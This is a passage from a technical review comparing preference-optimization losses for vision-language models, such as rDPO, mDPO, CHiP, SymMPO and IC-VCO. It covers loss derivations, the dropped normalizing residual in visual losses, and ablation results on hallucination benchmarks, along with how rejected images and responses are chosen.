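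The anchor does change the direction of each step. In the calculation with two gradients, it adds a second copy of the gradient for the original image. The log-probability with the original image changes in proportion to 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so it rises, while the log-probability with the retrieved image changes in proportion to 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, so it falls. The gap widens by 1.2 instead of 1.8, so the model separates the images more slowly but keeps the chosen response likely.

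*mDPO* tests the effect of removing each loss term separately, using the small Bunny-3B model. One of the benchmarks, Object HalBench, counts how many of a model's image descriptions mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Training loss | MMHalBench score (higher is better) | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
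| DPO + visual loss | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO + visual loss + anchor | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The third row has the same form as rDPO. The visual loss is clearly more useful than the anchor when each is used alone, but on MMHalBench the two together gain 0.68 points, more than twice the sum of their separate gains (0.30). The visual loss seems to help much more when the anchor keeps the chosen response from losing probability. This suggests that Re-Align could gain from adding the anchor, although the evidence comes from one small model with cropped images and may not transfer to retrieved photographs. The anchor would add almost no computation, because DPO already computes both of the probabilities in it.

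About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, questions that contain a false claim about the picture. On these, DPO scored 1.50 and mDPO scored 4.17. On questions about attributes, mDPO scored slightly lower than DPO (3.08 compared with 3.25), and both scored below the untuned model (3.92).

Adding more anchors did not improve the results. Another anchor, which keeps the rejected response's reward below zero, left the MMHalBench score almost unchanged at 2.98. When an anchor for the rejected image was also added, the score fell to 2.85, and the share of Object HalBench responses with a false object rose from 27.0% to 34.7%.

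### Adding finer and broader comparisons

CHiP keeps the text and visual losses and makes the text side finer. It adds two terms:

L_CHiP = L_vDPO + L_DPO + λ L_segment + γ L_token

The segment term is another DPO loss, but its log-probabilities give more weight to the words that differ between the two responses than to the words they share. The token term measures how much the model's predictions differ from the reference model's at each position in the two responses. Fu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and chose λ by experiment, using 1 for one model and 3 for another.

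The segment term would suit Re-Align's data well. The two soccer descriptions differ in only six short places, and ordinary DPO gives those words no extra weight. In a long description, many small shifts in the shared words could hide the effect of one false noun.

Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, using noisy copies of the original images as the rejected images. They then removed the loss terms one at a time.

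| Training loss | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) | MMHalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| DPO + visual loss | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO + segment and token terms | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| All four | 4.9 | 39.6 |

The second row again has the form of rDPO. On 300 Object HalBench examples, the visual loss on its own improves about four responses, too few to rule out chance. Added to the finer text losses, it improves about 13. The anchor experiments showed the same pattern on a different model with different data. In both papers, the plain sum of text and visual losses is only modestly better than DPO, and the large gains come when a further term is present.

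*MCM-DPO* instead compares more combinations of inputs. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) designed it for alt text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. Each example has an image, the text of the social media post around it, and the alt text, and each part has a good version and a bad one. Each loss term compares the all-good example with one in which at least one part is bad. There are seven ways to choose the bad parts, so there are seven terms. The term that replaces only the alt text has a weight of 1, the two that replace only the image or only the post have a weight of 0.5 each, and the four that replace two or three parts have a weight of 0.2 each.

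Re-Align's records have only two parts to swap, the image and the response, which allows three comparisons. rDPO uses two of them. The third would compare the chosen response under the original image with the rejected response under the retrieved image. This comparison is harmless in MCM-DPO, because the rejected image is a noisy copy of the original and the rejected text is a worse description. In Re-Align, the changed parts of the rejected response describe the retrieved image, so training against that pairing would often penalize correct details.

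On the Pinterest part of the alt-text data, DPO scored 157.7 on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches a human description. mDPO scored 183.9 and MCM-DPO 208.0. Without the term that swaps all three parts, MCM-DPO dropped to 165.2. Human judges preferred MCM-DPO in 39% of cases and DPO in 10%. But the ablation row for MCM-DPO without the two-part comparisons has the same four scores, to the second decimal, as the row for a different experiment with random rejected images. Separate training runs would almost never produce that match, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

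The extra comparisons help less with hallucination. Fu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.6 on RLHF-V with MCM-DPO and tested it on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. The share of descriptions with a hallucination was 48.6% before training, 38.9% after DPO and 27.9% after MCM-DPO. Training the same model on the same preference data with CHiP lowered the share to 24.5%.

However, CHiP's lower rate came with lower coverage, which is the percentage of objects in a picture that the description mentions. On AMBER, coverage fell from 61.0 to 57.8 with CHiP, while MCM-DPO kept it at 61.2. With mDPO, coverage fell from 75.6 to 67.4 for Bunny-3B but hardly changed for a LLaVA model. A model can avoid false objects by naming fewer objects, which probably explains some of the reported reduction in hallucination.

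The two papers also tested whether preference training should update the vision encoder or leave it frozen. With CHiP, training the encoder raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 39.6% to 43.8%. With MCM-DPO, it made little difference: CIDEr went from 206.0 to 208.0 if the encoder had been trained in an earlier stage, and from 187.0 to 184.8 if it had not. Visual losses don't seem to need a trainable encoder, which suggests that much of their effect comes from changing how the language model uses the visual information it already receives.

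### What the visual loss adds in Re-Align

Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same data with DPO and with rDPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of the visual loss. The adversarial part of POPE asks about absent objects that often appear with the objects in the picture.

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | ScienceQA | POPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.02 | 85.10 |
| DPO | 66.26 | 85.23 |
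| rDPO | 68.10 | 85.16 |

On ScienceQA, the visual loss accounts for 1.84 of the 2.08 points of improvement. On POPE, it adds nothing, and rDPO scores a negligible 0.07 points below DPO. Xing and colleagues write that rDPO consistently surpasses DPO, but the POPE result doesn't quite support that.

The pattern is also the reverse of what we would expect from the argument for the visual loss. If training on pairs of images ties the answers more firmly to the picture, the benefit should appear on POPE's questions about whether an object is present. Instead it appears on school science questions, which depend largely on recall and reasoning. One possible reason is that POPE leaves less room to improve, since the untuned model already scores 85. Another is that rDPO doubles the upward push on the chosen response at the start of training. GPT-4o mini wrote those responses, so the model may improve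 just from imitating a stronger model more. Adding the anchor term to DPO without the retrieved images would test this second explanation better than doubling DPO's text loss, which would also double the push against the rejected response.

Xing and colleagues also varied the relative weight of the two losses. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the rows for weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 are identical in all five columns. Different weights should produce slightly different models, which would be very unlikely to tie on every measure. Most likely someone copied one row or tested the same model three times. Unless a later version corrects the table, the results can't show which weight is best or that the weight doesn't matter.

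The other papers don't fill this gap. mDPO adds its losses without weights. CHiP gives the visual loss a weight of 1 on the grounds that a whole image, like a whole response, carries the full meaning. MCM-DPO fixes the weight at 0.5, on the view that the single comparisons are well studied. It does vary the weight of the four broader comparisons, and CIDEr fell from 208.0 at a weight of 0.2 to 173.8 at a weight of 1. Weights can therefore matter when several preference losses are combined, so rDPO's equal weights are a convenient default that still needs a proper test.

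## Is it valid to compare the same answer under two different images?

The visual preference loss compares two images, so DPO's derivation doesn't justify it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) both raised this objection. They are right about the mathematics, but experiments so far give little sign that the gap harms a trained model.

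### The term that doesn't cancel

Write R(y, v) for the implicit reward of an answer, so that its full score is R(y, v) + β log Z(x, v). The chosen response then has one score with the original image and another with the retrieved image:

r(x, v, y_w) = R(y_w, v) + β log Z(x, v)

r(x, v_l, y_w) = R(y_w, v_l) + β log Z(x, v_l)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

r(x, v, y_w) − r(x, v_l, y_w) = [R(y_w, v) − R(y_w, v_l)] + c

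c = β log Z(x, v) − β log Z(x, v_l)

The part in square brackets is the visual margin m_v, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the loss −log σ(m_v + c). Re-Align, mDPO and CHiP all use −log σ(m_v), which is equivalent to setting the residual c to zero for every record. Dropping c moves the decision boundary, where the two sides are evenly matched, from m_v = −c to m_v = 0, and the size of this shift differs between records.

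Z(x, v) averages exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so it is large when that model answers well for the image. This makes c large and positive when the reference model does well on the original image and badly on the retrieved one.

### A comparison that comes out backwards

Suppose the original photograph shows a screwdriver, the retrieved one shows a chisel, and the model can give only two answers. "A screwdriver" is right for the first photograph and close to right for the second, so it scores 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. "A toilet brush" scores 0 for both. With β at 0.1, Z for the original image is 0.9 × e² + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75.

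| "A screwdriver" | Original image | Retrieved image |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Probability before training | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Z | 6.75 | 1.34 |
| β log Z | 0.191 | 0.030 |
| Probability after ideal training | 0.985 | 0.405 |
| Implicit reward | 0.009 | 0.070 |

The answer is better for the original image by 0.1, yet the visual margin is 0.009 − 0.070 = −0.061. Adding the residual, 0.191 − 0.030 = 0.161, restores the correct difference of 0.1. Without it, the visual loss for this ideally trained model is 0.724, which is higher than the 0.693 before training. The sign reverses because the model already gave the right answer a probability of 90%, which left little room for it to grow, unlike the probability of the near miss.

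A clearer contrast between the images avoids the problem. If the second photograph shows a toilet brush, and the two answers score 0 and 0.2 for it, the visual margin is 0.190 against a true difference of 0.2. In general, ideal training raises the probability of an answer whose exp(r/β) is above the average Z and lowers the others, so the margin has the right sign whenever the chosen response is above average for its own image and below average for the other. The sign can be wrong only if the response is still fairly good for the second image or fairly poor for the first. Retrieval selects similar photographs, so it is more likely than random choice to produce the first case.

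### What the residual does to training

Liu and colleagues worked out how omitting the residual, c, affects a training step. The residual does not depend on the parameters being trained, so omitting it leaves the direction of a single record's step the same and changes only its weight, from σ(−(m_v + c)) to σ(−m_v). For a margin of 0.6, the visual loss uses a weight of 0.354, whereas the full formula gives 0.250 if c is 0.5 and 0.475 if c is −0.5. Over a whole dataset, these differences change which records have the most influence. Liu and colleagues argue that the model then learns too much from uninformative images and too little from complex ones, but they don't measure c.

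Ordinary preference data can't determine c, because it only compares answers to the same image. Suppose every answer about the chisel photograph received an extra 0.2 points. The ranking of those answers would stay the same, and so would the ideal model, because Z would grow by exactly enough to compensate. But c would fall from 0.161 to −0.039, and "A screwdriver" would score higher with the chisel than with the screwdriver. To determine c, someone must first decide what makes an answer to one image better than an answer to a different image.

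Setting c to zero is one such decision, because it treats the implicit reward itself as the score. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* calls the resulting objective biased, which is a little too strong when the data don't determine a true value. The fair criticism is that the papers proposing visual losses made this choice without justifying it.

### Reading the loss as a contrastive objective

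The visual comparison also has a justification that doesn't involve Z. Suppose someone picks one of the two photographs at random, and the model writes the response y_w about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the photograph was the original is

P(v | x, y_w) = πθ(y_w | x, v) / [πθ(y_w | x, v) + πθ(y_w | x, v_l)] = σ( log πθ(y_w | x, v) − log πθ(y_w | x, v_l) )

It is valid to ask which of two images a response describes. If both images are equally likely beforehand, and the response has a probability of 0.30 with the original and 0.10 with the other, there is a 75% chance that it describes the original. The visual loss trains the model to increase the log-odds of the original image relative to the reference model, scaled by β. This is a contrastive objective, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

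Under this reading, DPO no longer guarantees that the best model balances score against drift as β specifies. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect a β chosen for the text loss to suit the visual loss as well.

### Symmetric losses

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, openly replace preference with contrast. Their method, S-VCO, needs a second answer y_l that is right for the second image and wrong for the first. It also compares each image with no image at all, written ∅:

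L_VCO(v, y_w, v_l) = −log σ( R(y_w, v) − R(y_w, ∅) ) − log σ( R(y_w, ∅) − R(y_w, v_l) )

L_S-VCO = L_VCO(v, y_w, v_l) + L_VCO(v_l, y_l, v)

The first term makes the answer more likely with the right image than with none, and the second makes it less likely with the wrong image than with none. The published formula allows a different β in each term. Wu and colleagues included the no-image case because, on 1,000 captioned image pairs, an untuned VLM gave captions the highest probability with no image and the lowest with the matching one.

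S-VCO only partly cancels the residual. Every term compares two different inputs, so each has a residual, but the mirrored half of the loss reverses the signs. If the first two terms leave out residuals A and B, the other two leave out −B and −A, provided β is the same throughout. The cancellation is partial because each residual is inside its own log σ. In a simpler symmetric loss with two margins of 0.6 and residuals of 0.5 and −0.5, the correct weights are 0.250 and 0.475, which total 0.725. Ignoring the residuals gives a total of 0.709, an error of about 2%. In a one-sided loss with a residual of 0.5, the error is over 40%.

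Wu and colleagues made the loss symmetric for a different reason. Most of their second images are synthetic, so a model could learn to reject any image that looks artificial. The mirrored half of the loss prevents this because the synthetic image is the right one for the other answer. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on about 11,000 image pairs that differ in one detail, such as an object, a color, a count or a position.

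| Training on the same image pairs | Average gain over the untuned model (%) | MMHalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating both correct answers | −1.96 | 2.68 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 2.92 |
| mDPO | 4.67 | 3.04 |
| L_VCO, one side only | 5.98 | 3.16 |
| S-VCO | 8.59 | 3.28 |

The one-sided loss did better than DPO despite its residual. Adding the mirrored half brought another 2.6 points, and the first row suggests that this gain doesn't come only from seeing a second correct answer. It could also come from the partial cancellation, blocking the shortcut, or both.

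SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, removes the residual completely. It uses the same two images and two answers but compares the answers within each image:

L_pair = −log σ( R(y_w, v) − R(y_l, v) ) − log σ( R(y_l, v_l) − R(y_w, v_l) )

Each comparison uses a single image, so its Z cancels as in ordinary DPO. The mirrored term also removes the text shortcut. If training makes y_w more likely than y_l whatever the image, one margin rises and the other falls by the same amount. For example, moving the margins from zero to 0.4 and −0.4 raises the total loss from 1.386 to 1.426. The model can lower the total loss only by making its preference depend on the image. This loss and a symmetric comparison of images both increase the same sum, R(y_w, v) + R(y_l, v_l) − R(y_l, v) − R(y_w, v_l), but group its four terms differently.

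The full SymMPO objective also includes ordinary DPO with a separately written rejected response, anchor terms for both correct answers, and a small penalty when the two margins in L_pair differ in size. Liu and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve each image's nearest neighbor, then produced a new answer for that neighbor. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 21,400 of these examples.

| Training loss | MMHalBench score | AMBER, yes-or-no accuracy (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) |
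|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.44 | 71.3 | 12.9 |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 80.6 | 19.9 |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 82.6 | 19.5 |
| SymMPO without L_pair | 2.53 | 81.7 | 18.1 |
| SymMPO without the margin penalty | 2.40 | 82.0 | 21.1 |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on all three measures, though plain DPO was best on Object HalBench. The ablations don't show that the residual caused the gains. Removing the margin penalty, which has a weight of only 0.0001, lowered the MMHalBench score more than removing L_pair did. MMHalBench has 96 images, so some of these differences may be noise.

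### Putting both images in one input

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* proposes in-context visual contrastive optimization, or IC-VCO, which shows the model both images at once. Let M be the two images in random order, and let x1 be the question with an added instruction to respond based on the original image. The loss is

L_multi = −log σ( β log [πθ(y_w | x1, M) / π0(y_w | x1, M)] − β log [πθ(y_l | x1, M) / π0(y_l | x1, M)] )

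A mirrored term points the model to the other image and makes y_l the preferred answer. Both answers in each comparison share the same input, so Z(x1, M) cancels, leaving no residual.

Users normally supply one image, so the method also trains on single images. Its objective for the original image is

L = ½ [ 0.75 (L_multi + L_multi-anchor) + 1.75 (L_DPO + L_anchor) + 0.3 L_distill ]

The method then adds the same expression with the images and answers exchanged. The distillation term uses the model's preference with both images as a target for its preference with one. It applies only if the two-image preference is correct and more confident than the single-image preference. The L_DPO term and its exchanged version together are SymMPO's L_pair, so IC-VCO adds the two-image comparison and the distillation.

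The paper compares the methods on two VLMs with 7 billion parameters. Some runs used synthetic second images, and others used edited copies of the originals. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Leaves a residual? | Interleave, synthetic | Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | Yes | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
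| S-VCO | Yes | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO, without its extra DPO term | No | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | No | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO comes first in every column, but the rest of the table doesn't support the theory behind it. Both methods that leave a residual do better than DPO in all four columns. The most informative comparison is between mDPO and SymMPO, since both include anchor terms and only mDPO leaves a residual. They differ by less than 0.2 points in every column, and each is better in two.

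Other parts of IC-VCO may explain its lead. Removing the anchor terms lowered its score on Interleave with edited images from 63.35 to 61.15, below both mDPO and SymMPO. Much of the lead also comes from BLINK, a visual perception test that includes questions about several images at once. IC-VCO is the only method in the table that trains on multi-image inputs. Without BLINK, its lead over the best other method falls to about half a point on Interleave and nearly disappears on OneVision.

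The paper also tests the residual more directly. With single images, swapping the image instead of the answer lowered the average score by 1.97 points on synthetic data and 0.56 on edited data. But this swap changes what the model learns from as well as the residual. In a second test, the model received both images, and the loss compared the same answer under the two instructions. This lowered the score by less, but it also changes both things at once. A cleaner test would add artificial offsets of various sizes to ordinary DPO and record how much the scores fall.

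Results from a loss with several rejected images also suggest that the residual isn't decisive. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the model to favor the original image over three others, which leaves three residuals per record. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the RLHF-V data, their method improved on the untuned model by an average of 30.1% over nine measures, compared with 21.1% for DPO, 5.6% for CHiP and 0.2% for mDPO. The best and worst of these methods both ignore the residual, so something else must account for most of the difference between them.

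### The unused pair in Re-Align's data

Re-Align's records already contain the second matched pair that a symmetric loss needs, the retrieved image v_l and the rejected response y_l. A VLM filled in y_l with v_l as input, so y_l should describe v_l better than the preferred response y_w does. But rDPO never uses y_l and v_l together.

A developer could keep Re-Align's text loss, which is the first half of L_pair, and replace its visual loss with the second half of L_pair. This would remove the residual but require computing one more log-probability per record. Xing and colleagues report no such experiment, and the near tie between mDPO and SymMPO suggests the gain might be small.

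The second pair is also less reliable than the first. GPT-4o mini wrote y_w for the original image, but y_l still contains details from that image, and some of the words the VLM filled in may fit neither photograph. These errors do little harm when y_l is only the rejected answer, but they matter more when the model is trained to prefer it.

How much the leftover details matter depends on the loss. L_pair requires only that y_l fit the retrieved image better than y_w does. False details that the two responses share largely cancel in the subtraction, so the main risk is in the words the VLM filled in. An anchor term for y_l would be more dangerous because it raises the probability of the whole response, including the leftover details. Anchoring only y_w would be safer.

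The pseudocode error that stores the last retrieved image would also be more harmful in a symmetric loss, because it would pair y_l with an image that may not be the one the VLM received when it generated y_l.

Other methods take more care with the second answer. SymMPO writes it separately, from a detailed caption of the retrieved image. IC-VCO uses a VLM to check each edited image and its answer, and discarded about 9% of the samples. IC-VCO also used a VLM to examine 100 samples from MIA-DPO, a method that adds unrelated images as distractors, and found that only 21 could support a symmetric comparison. Re-Align's pairs should do much better because the VLM filled the gaps using the second image, but a similar check of y_l against v_l would be a sensible first step.

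## Does retrieval give better rejected examples than other methods?

Re-Align uses retrieved photographs for both its rejected responses and its rejected images. Other methods get rejected images by damaging or editing the original, and rejected responses by editing a good answer or collecting the model's own mistakes. In the experiment closest to a fair test of rejected images, similar photographs did no better than random ones. The case for retrieval is stronger for rejected responses, because it changes only a few words, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

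### What each kind of rejected image can teach

The visual preference loss is meant to train a model to check whether a response is true of the image. But if every rejected image contains a gray patch, the model can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of any description when the patch is present, without learning anything about what the photographs show.

| Rejected image | What changes | What could give it away |
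|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Part of the edge disappears | Objects that end at the border |
| Random mask | Random patches disappear | Flat patches |
| Noise | Fine detail disappears but the layout stays | Grain over the whole picture |
| Rotation | Only the orientation changes | The tilt |
| Black image | Everything disappears | The lack of any picture |
| Mask over a chosen object | One object disappears but the scene stays | A flat patch in place of the object |
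| Edited or generated image | One chosen detail changes | Traces of the image generator |
| Retrieved photograph | A similar scene replaces the original | No visible damage |
| Random photograph | An unrelated scene replaces the original | The subject |

A good rejected image makes the chosen response false but is otherwise hard to tell apart from the chosen image. These two aims conflict. A black image makes every description false, but a model can recognize it without checking for any of the objects described. Cropping a strip of grass from the soccer photograph leaves the description true, so the loss trains the model to give a correct answer lower probability. Rotation almost always has the same fault, because the description is still true of the rotated image.

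A retrieved photograph has no visible damage, but the response may also be true of it. To measure how close their retrieved images are to the originals, Xing and colleagues compared the CLIP embedding of a detailed description of each original with the embeddings of three images. The average cosine similarity was 0.278 for the original, 0.238 for a retrieved image and 0.069 for a random one, so the retrieved image fits the description almost as well as the original does. This makes the comparison demanding, but only if the two images differ in something the response mentions.

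### Masks that hide the important part

Feng and colleagues compared five ways of damaging an image while keeping the rest of their method fixed. Their own version uses CLIP to choose one of 30 random masks, each covering 9% of the image. The alternatives were random masks over 30% of the image's blocks, rotation by 10 to 80 degrees, random crops, and a completely black image. They trained on 22,000 preference pairs covering 13,000 images.

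| Rejected image | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (LLaVA-v1.5-7B) | 2.11 | 54 | 36.4 |
| Mask chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 36 | 10.3 |
| Black image | 2.90 | 41 | 12.3 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 42 | 11.3 |
| Random blocks | 2.64 | 42 | 14.1 |
| Rotation | 2.47 | 46 | 12.5 |

The chosen mask is best on every measure, but every version cuts the hallucination rate on AMBER by more than 60%. So most of the improvement doesn't depend on how the researchers made the rejected image. The differences between versions are also small in absolute terms. On MMHalBench, the gap between 36% and 41% is about five answers.

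The chosen mask hides less than a third of the area that the random blocks hide, yet it works better. This suggests that where the mask falls matters more than how much it covers. But the comparison changes both, and a random mask over 9% of the image would have been a better control.

The black image came second on MMHalBench, even though it is the easiest to recognize as the rejected one and should have taught the model the least if visible damage were the main problem. Rotation, which leaves nearly every description true, came last. Making the chosen response clearly false of the rejected image may therefore matter more than making that image hard to recognize. The AMBER results fit this idea less well, since crops did better there than the black image.

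It's unclear whether the weaker methods help at all. The paper also reports how each half of the loss performs by itself, but its labels are ambiguous, so the MMHalBench score for the text loss alone could be either 2.44 or 2.81. If it is 2.81, crops, random blocks and rotation all did worse on that benchmark than training without a rejected image.

These results may not carry over to rDPO, because the study used a quite different loss. That loss has no reference model, and its visual part rewards a wider gap at the same rate until the average token is about 90 times more likely with the original image than with the damaged one. The study also didn't include retrieved images, so it shows that the choice of damage matters somewhat, but not whether a real photograph would do better.

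### Removing the object that the model expects

A mask is more useful if it hides something that the model will mention anyway. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) search for such cases in *HII-DPO* and call the results hallucination-inducing images. A typical example is a bathroom with its sink masked, where many VLMs still mention a sink.

First, GroundingDINO, a model that finds named objects in images, searches the image for objects from 80 common categories. The pipeline then masks one kind of object and reruns the detector, repeating this until the detector no longer finds that kind of object. Finally, the VLM being trained describes the masked image ten times, and the pipeline keeps the image only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.

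The main method uses these images as the input to ordinary DPO, rather than as rejected images. The VLM itself writes both responses about the masked image. They share the same beginning and then diverge at one sentence. The detector determines which version of that sentence is accurate and which mentions an absent object, and the response with the accurate version becomes the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues also tried using the images as rejected examples, pairing each with its unmasked original. They added these pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on sentence-level preferences.

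| Training of LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Object HalBench, responses with a false object (%) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (%) | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 66.8 |
| DPO on images with a random object masked | 9.3 | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| DPO on hallucination-inducing images | 4.0 | 13.5 | 68.6 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 69.2 |
| SENTINEL with hallucination-inducing images as rejected images | 1.5 | 6.7 | 67.9 |

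The second and third rows differ only in whether the pipeline checks that the model wrongly says the missing object is present. That check more than halved the rate of false objects on Object HalBench, which is good evidence that images should target a model's own weaknesses. Part of the gain may come from a close match between training and test, because the pipeline and Object HalBench use the same 80 categories.

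Adding the rejected images cut hallucination again, but accuracy fell on all four general benchmarks in the comparison. Yang and colleagues blame the visual loss, which lowers the probability of the whole chosen response given the masked image, even though most of the response is still true of that image. The model may then become more cautious and write less. This explanation is plausible and would apply to retrieved images too. But the experiment compares using these rejected images with using none, so it doesn't show that they are better than retrieved ones.

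The paper argues that retrieval can't reliably produce difficult rejected images, because a retrieved photograph often loses the setting that prompts the false object. This is too strong as a general claim, since a search for images similar to a bathroom photograph will mostly return other bathrooms. A better objection is that the search can't specify a bathroom without a sink. Re-Align checks that the retrieved photograph changes the description, but not that the change involves something the model tends to get wrong.

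### Similar photographs against random ones

Li and colleagues come closest to testing retrieval directly. Their method, MISP-DPO, compares each original image with three real photographs from COCO, a large public image collection. They also trained versions that used three random photographs or the three most similar ones, keeping the preference pairs and the form of the loss the same.

MISP-DPO selects its photographs with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features. CLIP turns each image-question pair into a vector. The method subtracts a candidate's vector from the original's and passes the difference through the autoencoder. A candidate scores highly if the autoencoder rebuilds the difference poorly or if the difference activates the features strongly. The method then picks three high-scoring candidates whose features differ from one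 another.

This score does not favor photographs that resemble the original, but the ones the paper shows are still related to it. For a picture of a fruit cake, the method picked different cakes, other food such as sandwiches, and a scene in which a cake is only a minor detail.

The loss extends the visual preference loss to several rejected images. With R(y_w, v) as the implicit reward of the chosen response, and v_1, v_2 and v_3 as the rejected images, it is

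L = log [1 + exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + exp(a_3)], where a_i = R(y_w, v_i) − R(y_w, v)

With one rejected image, this loss is the same as Re-Align's visual loss. With three, each image's share of the training step is exp(a_i) divided by the sum of all three exponentials. If the values of a are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, the shares are 22%, 33% and 45%. The image that the model separates least from the original gets the largest share.

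The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of VLMs from Alibaba. MMVP tests visual detail using pairs of images that differ visibly but have very similar CLIP embeddings.

| Model | Rejected images | MMHalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | HallusionBench accuracy | POPE accuracy | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None (DPO) | 11.5 | 69.9 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
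| 7B | Three random | 16.7 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Three most similar | 12.5 | 69.8 | 87.2 | 77.7 |
| 7B | MISP-DPO | 11.5 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 79.0 |
| 3B | None (DPO) | 18.8 | 65.2 | 87.4 | 71.3 |
| 3B | Three random | 16.7 | 65.0 | 87.5 | 74.3 |
| 3B | Three most similar | 19.8 | 65.1 | 87.6 | 70.3 |
| 3B | MISP-DPO | 13.5 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 72.0 |

The paper reports nine measures for each of two models, or 18 in all. Similar photographs did better than random ones on nine of the 18 and worse on the other nine. They also did worse than plain DPO, which uses no rejected image, on 13. MISP-DPO did better than similar photographs on 17.

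Similar photographs gave the lowest MMVP score in the table for both models, although they should help most on this benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell near-identical images apart. Li and colleagues conclude that simply retrieving similar images doesn't provide challenging enough training. It is at least as likely that the most similar photographs matched the chosen response too well to serve as rejected images.

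Many of the differences in this experiment are small, and the paper doesn't estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs. On MMHalBench, the larger model's count is 12 answers with similar photographs and 11 with MISP-DPO. The gap is larger for the smaller model, at 19 answers against 13.

It also doesn't test the full Re-Align method, because it used the most similar photographs without Re-Align's check that they change the description. COCO is several times larger than Re-Align's collection of 11,000 images, so its closest matches were probably more similar than Re-Align's. Retrieval by similarity might work with Re-Align's check, but the results suggest that similarity alone isn't a good reason to choose a rejected image.

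MISP-DPO improved as the number of rejected images rose from one to three, then stopped improving, and its HallusionBench score fell with five. The comparison also included mixtures of cropped images, images altered with diffusion noise and photographs chosen by MISP-DPO. Because every mixture contained at least one of the chosen photographs, the results can't show whether retrieval works better than cropping or noise.

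### The comparison with mDPO

Xing and colleagues argue that a retrieved image gives a stronger contrast than the random crops in mDPO. Re-Align scores higher than mDPO on most tests in their tables.

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | ScienceQA | TextVQA | POPE, adversarial | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.02 | 58.18 | 85.10 | 64.1 |
| mDPO | 67.53 | 57.90 | 85.03 | 59.0 |
| Re-Align | 68.10 | 58.55 | 85.16 | 67.7 |

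Re-Align compares rDPO with released mDPO weights, which weren't trained on Re-Align's dataset. mDPO appeared in 2024, before that dataset existed, so the two models learned from different questions, chosen responses and rejected responses. mDPO also has an anchor term that rDPO lacks. Any of these differences could explain the results, so the comparison doesn't show that retrieval is better than cropping.

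The largest gap is on LLaVABench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a GPT model usually grades. Re-Align's chosen responses came from GPT-4o mini, so a shared style could explain some of the lead.

Yang and colleagues also tested mDPO and Re-Align using publicly released weights or data, and neither was consistently better. The 7B model named a false object in 30.7% of Object HalBench responses after training with mDPO and 36.2% with Re-Align, but Re-Align did slightly better on AMBER. With the 13B model, mDPO did better on both benchmarks. Their TextVQA scores also conflict with those of Xing and colleagues. Both teams report about 58 for the model before preference training, but Yang and colleagues report a drop to 48.0 with Re-Align and 47.3 with mDPO. The two teams probably ran the trained models differently.

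Later papers describe mDPO's rejected image differently. Xing and colleagues describe it first as a random crop and then as a random mask over 20% of the visual tokens, the pieces a VLM divides an image into. Li and colleagues describe it as an image made by diffusion, and Feng and colleagues as a completely uninformative image. If researchers retrain mDPO from these descriptions, they may be testing different methods under the same name. The settings can differ too. Li and colleagues ran mDPO with β at 0.1, its original value, but used 0.5 for their own method, which did poorly on MMHalBench at 0.1.

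A direct test would be to train two models with rDPO on Re-Align's records, one using the retrieved images and the other using crops of the original images. Re-Align's fine-tuning is quick, so the experiment would take little compute.

### Where rejected responses come from

The text loss needs a wrong answer instead of a wrong image, and there are several ways to get one.

| Method | How it gets a rejected response |
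|---|---|
| Re-Align | A VLM fills gaps in a good answer while looking at a similar photograph |
| POVID | GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, writes a version with errors |
| STIC | A VLM answers from a corrupted image |
| VaPR | A language model edits a few words of a good answer |
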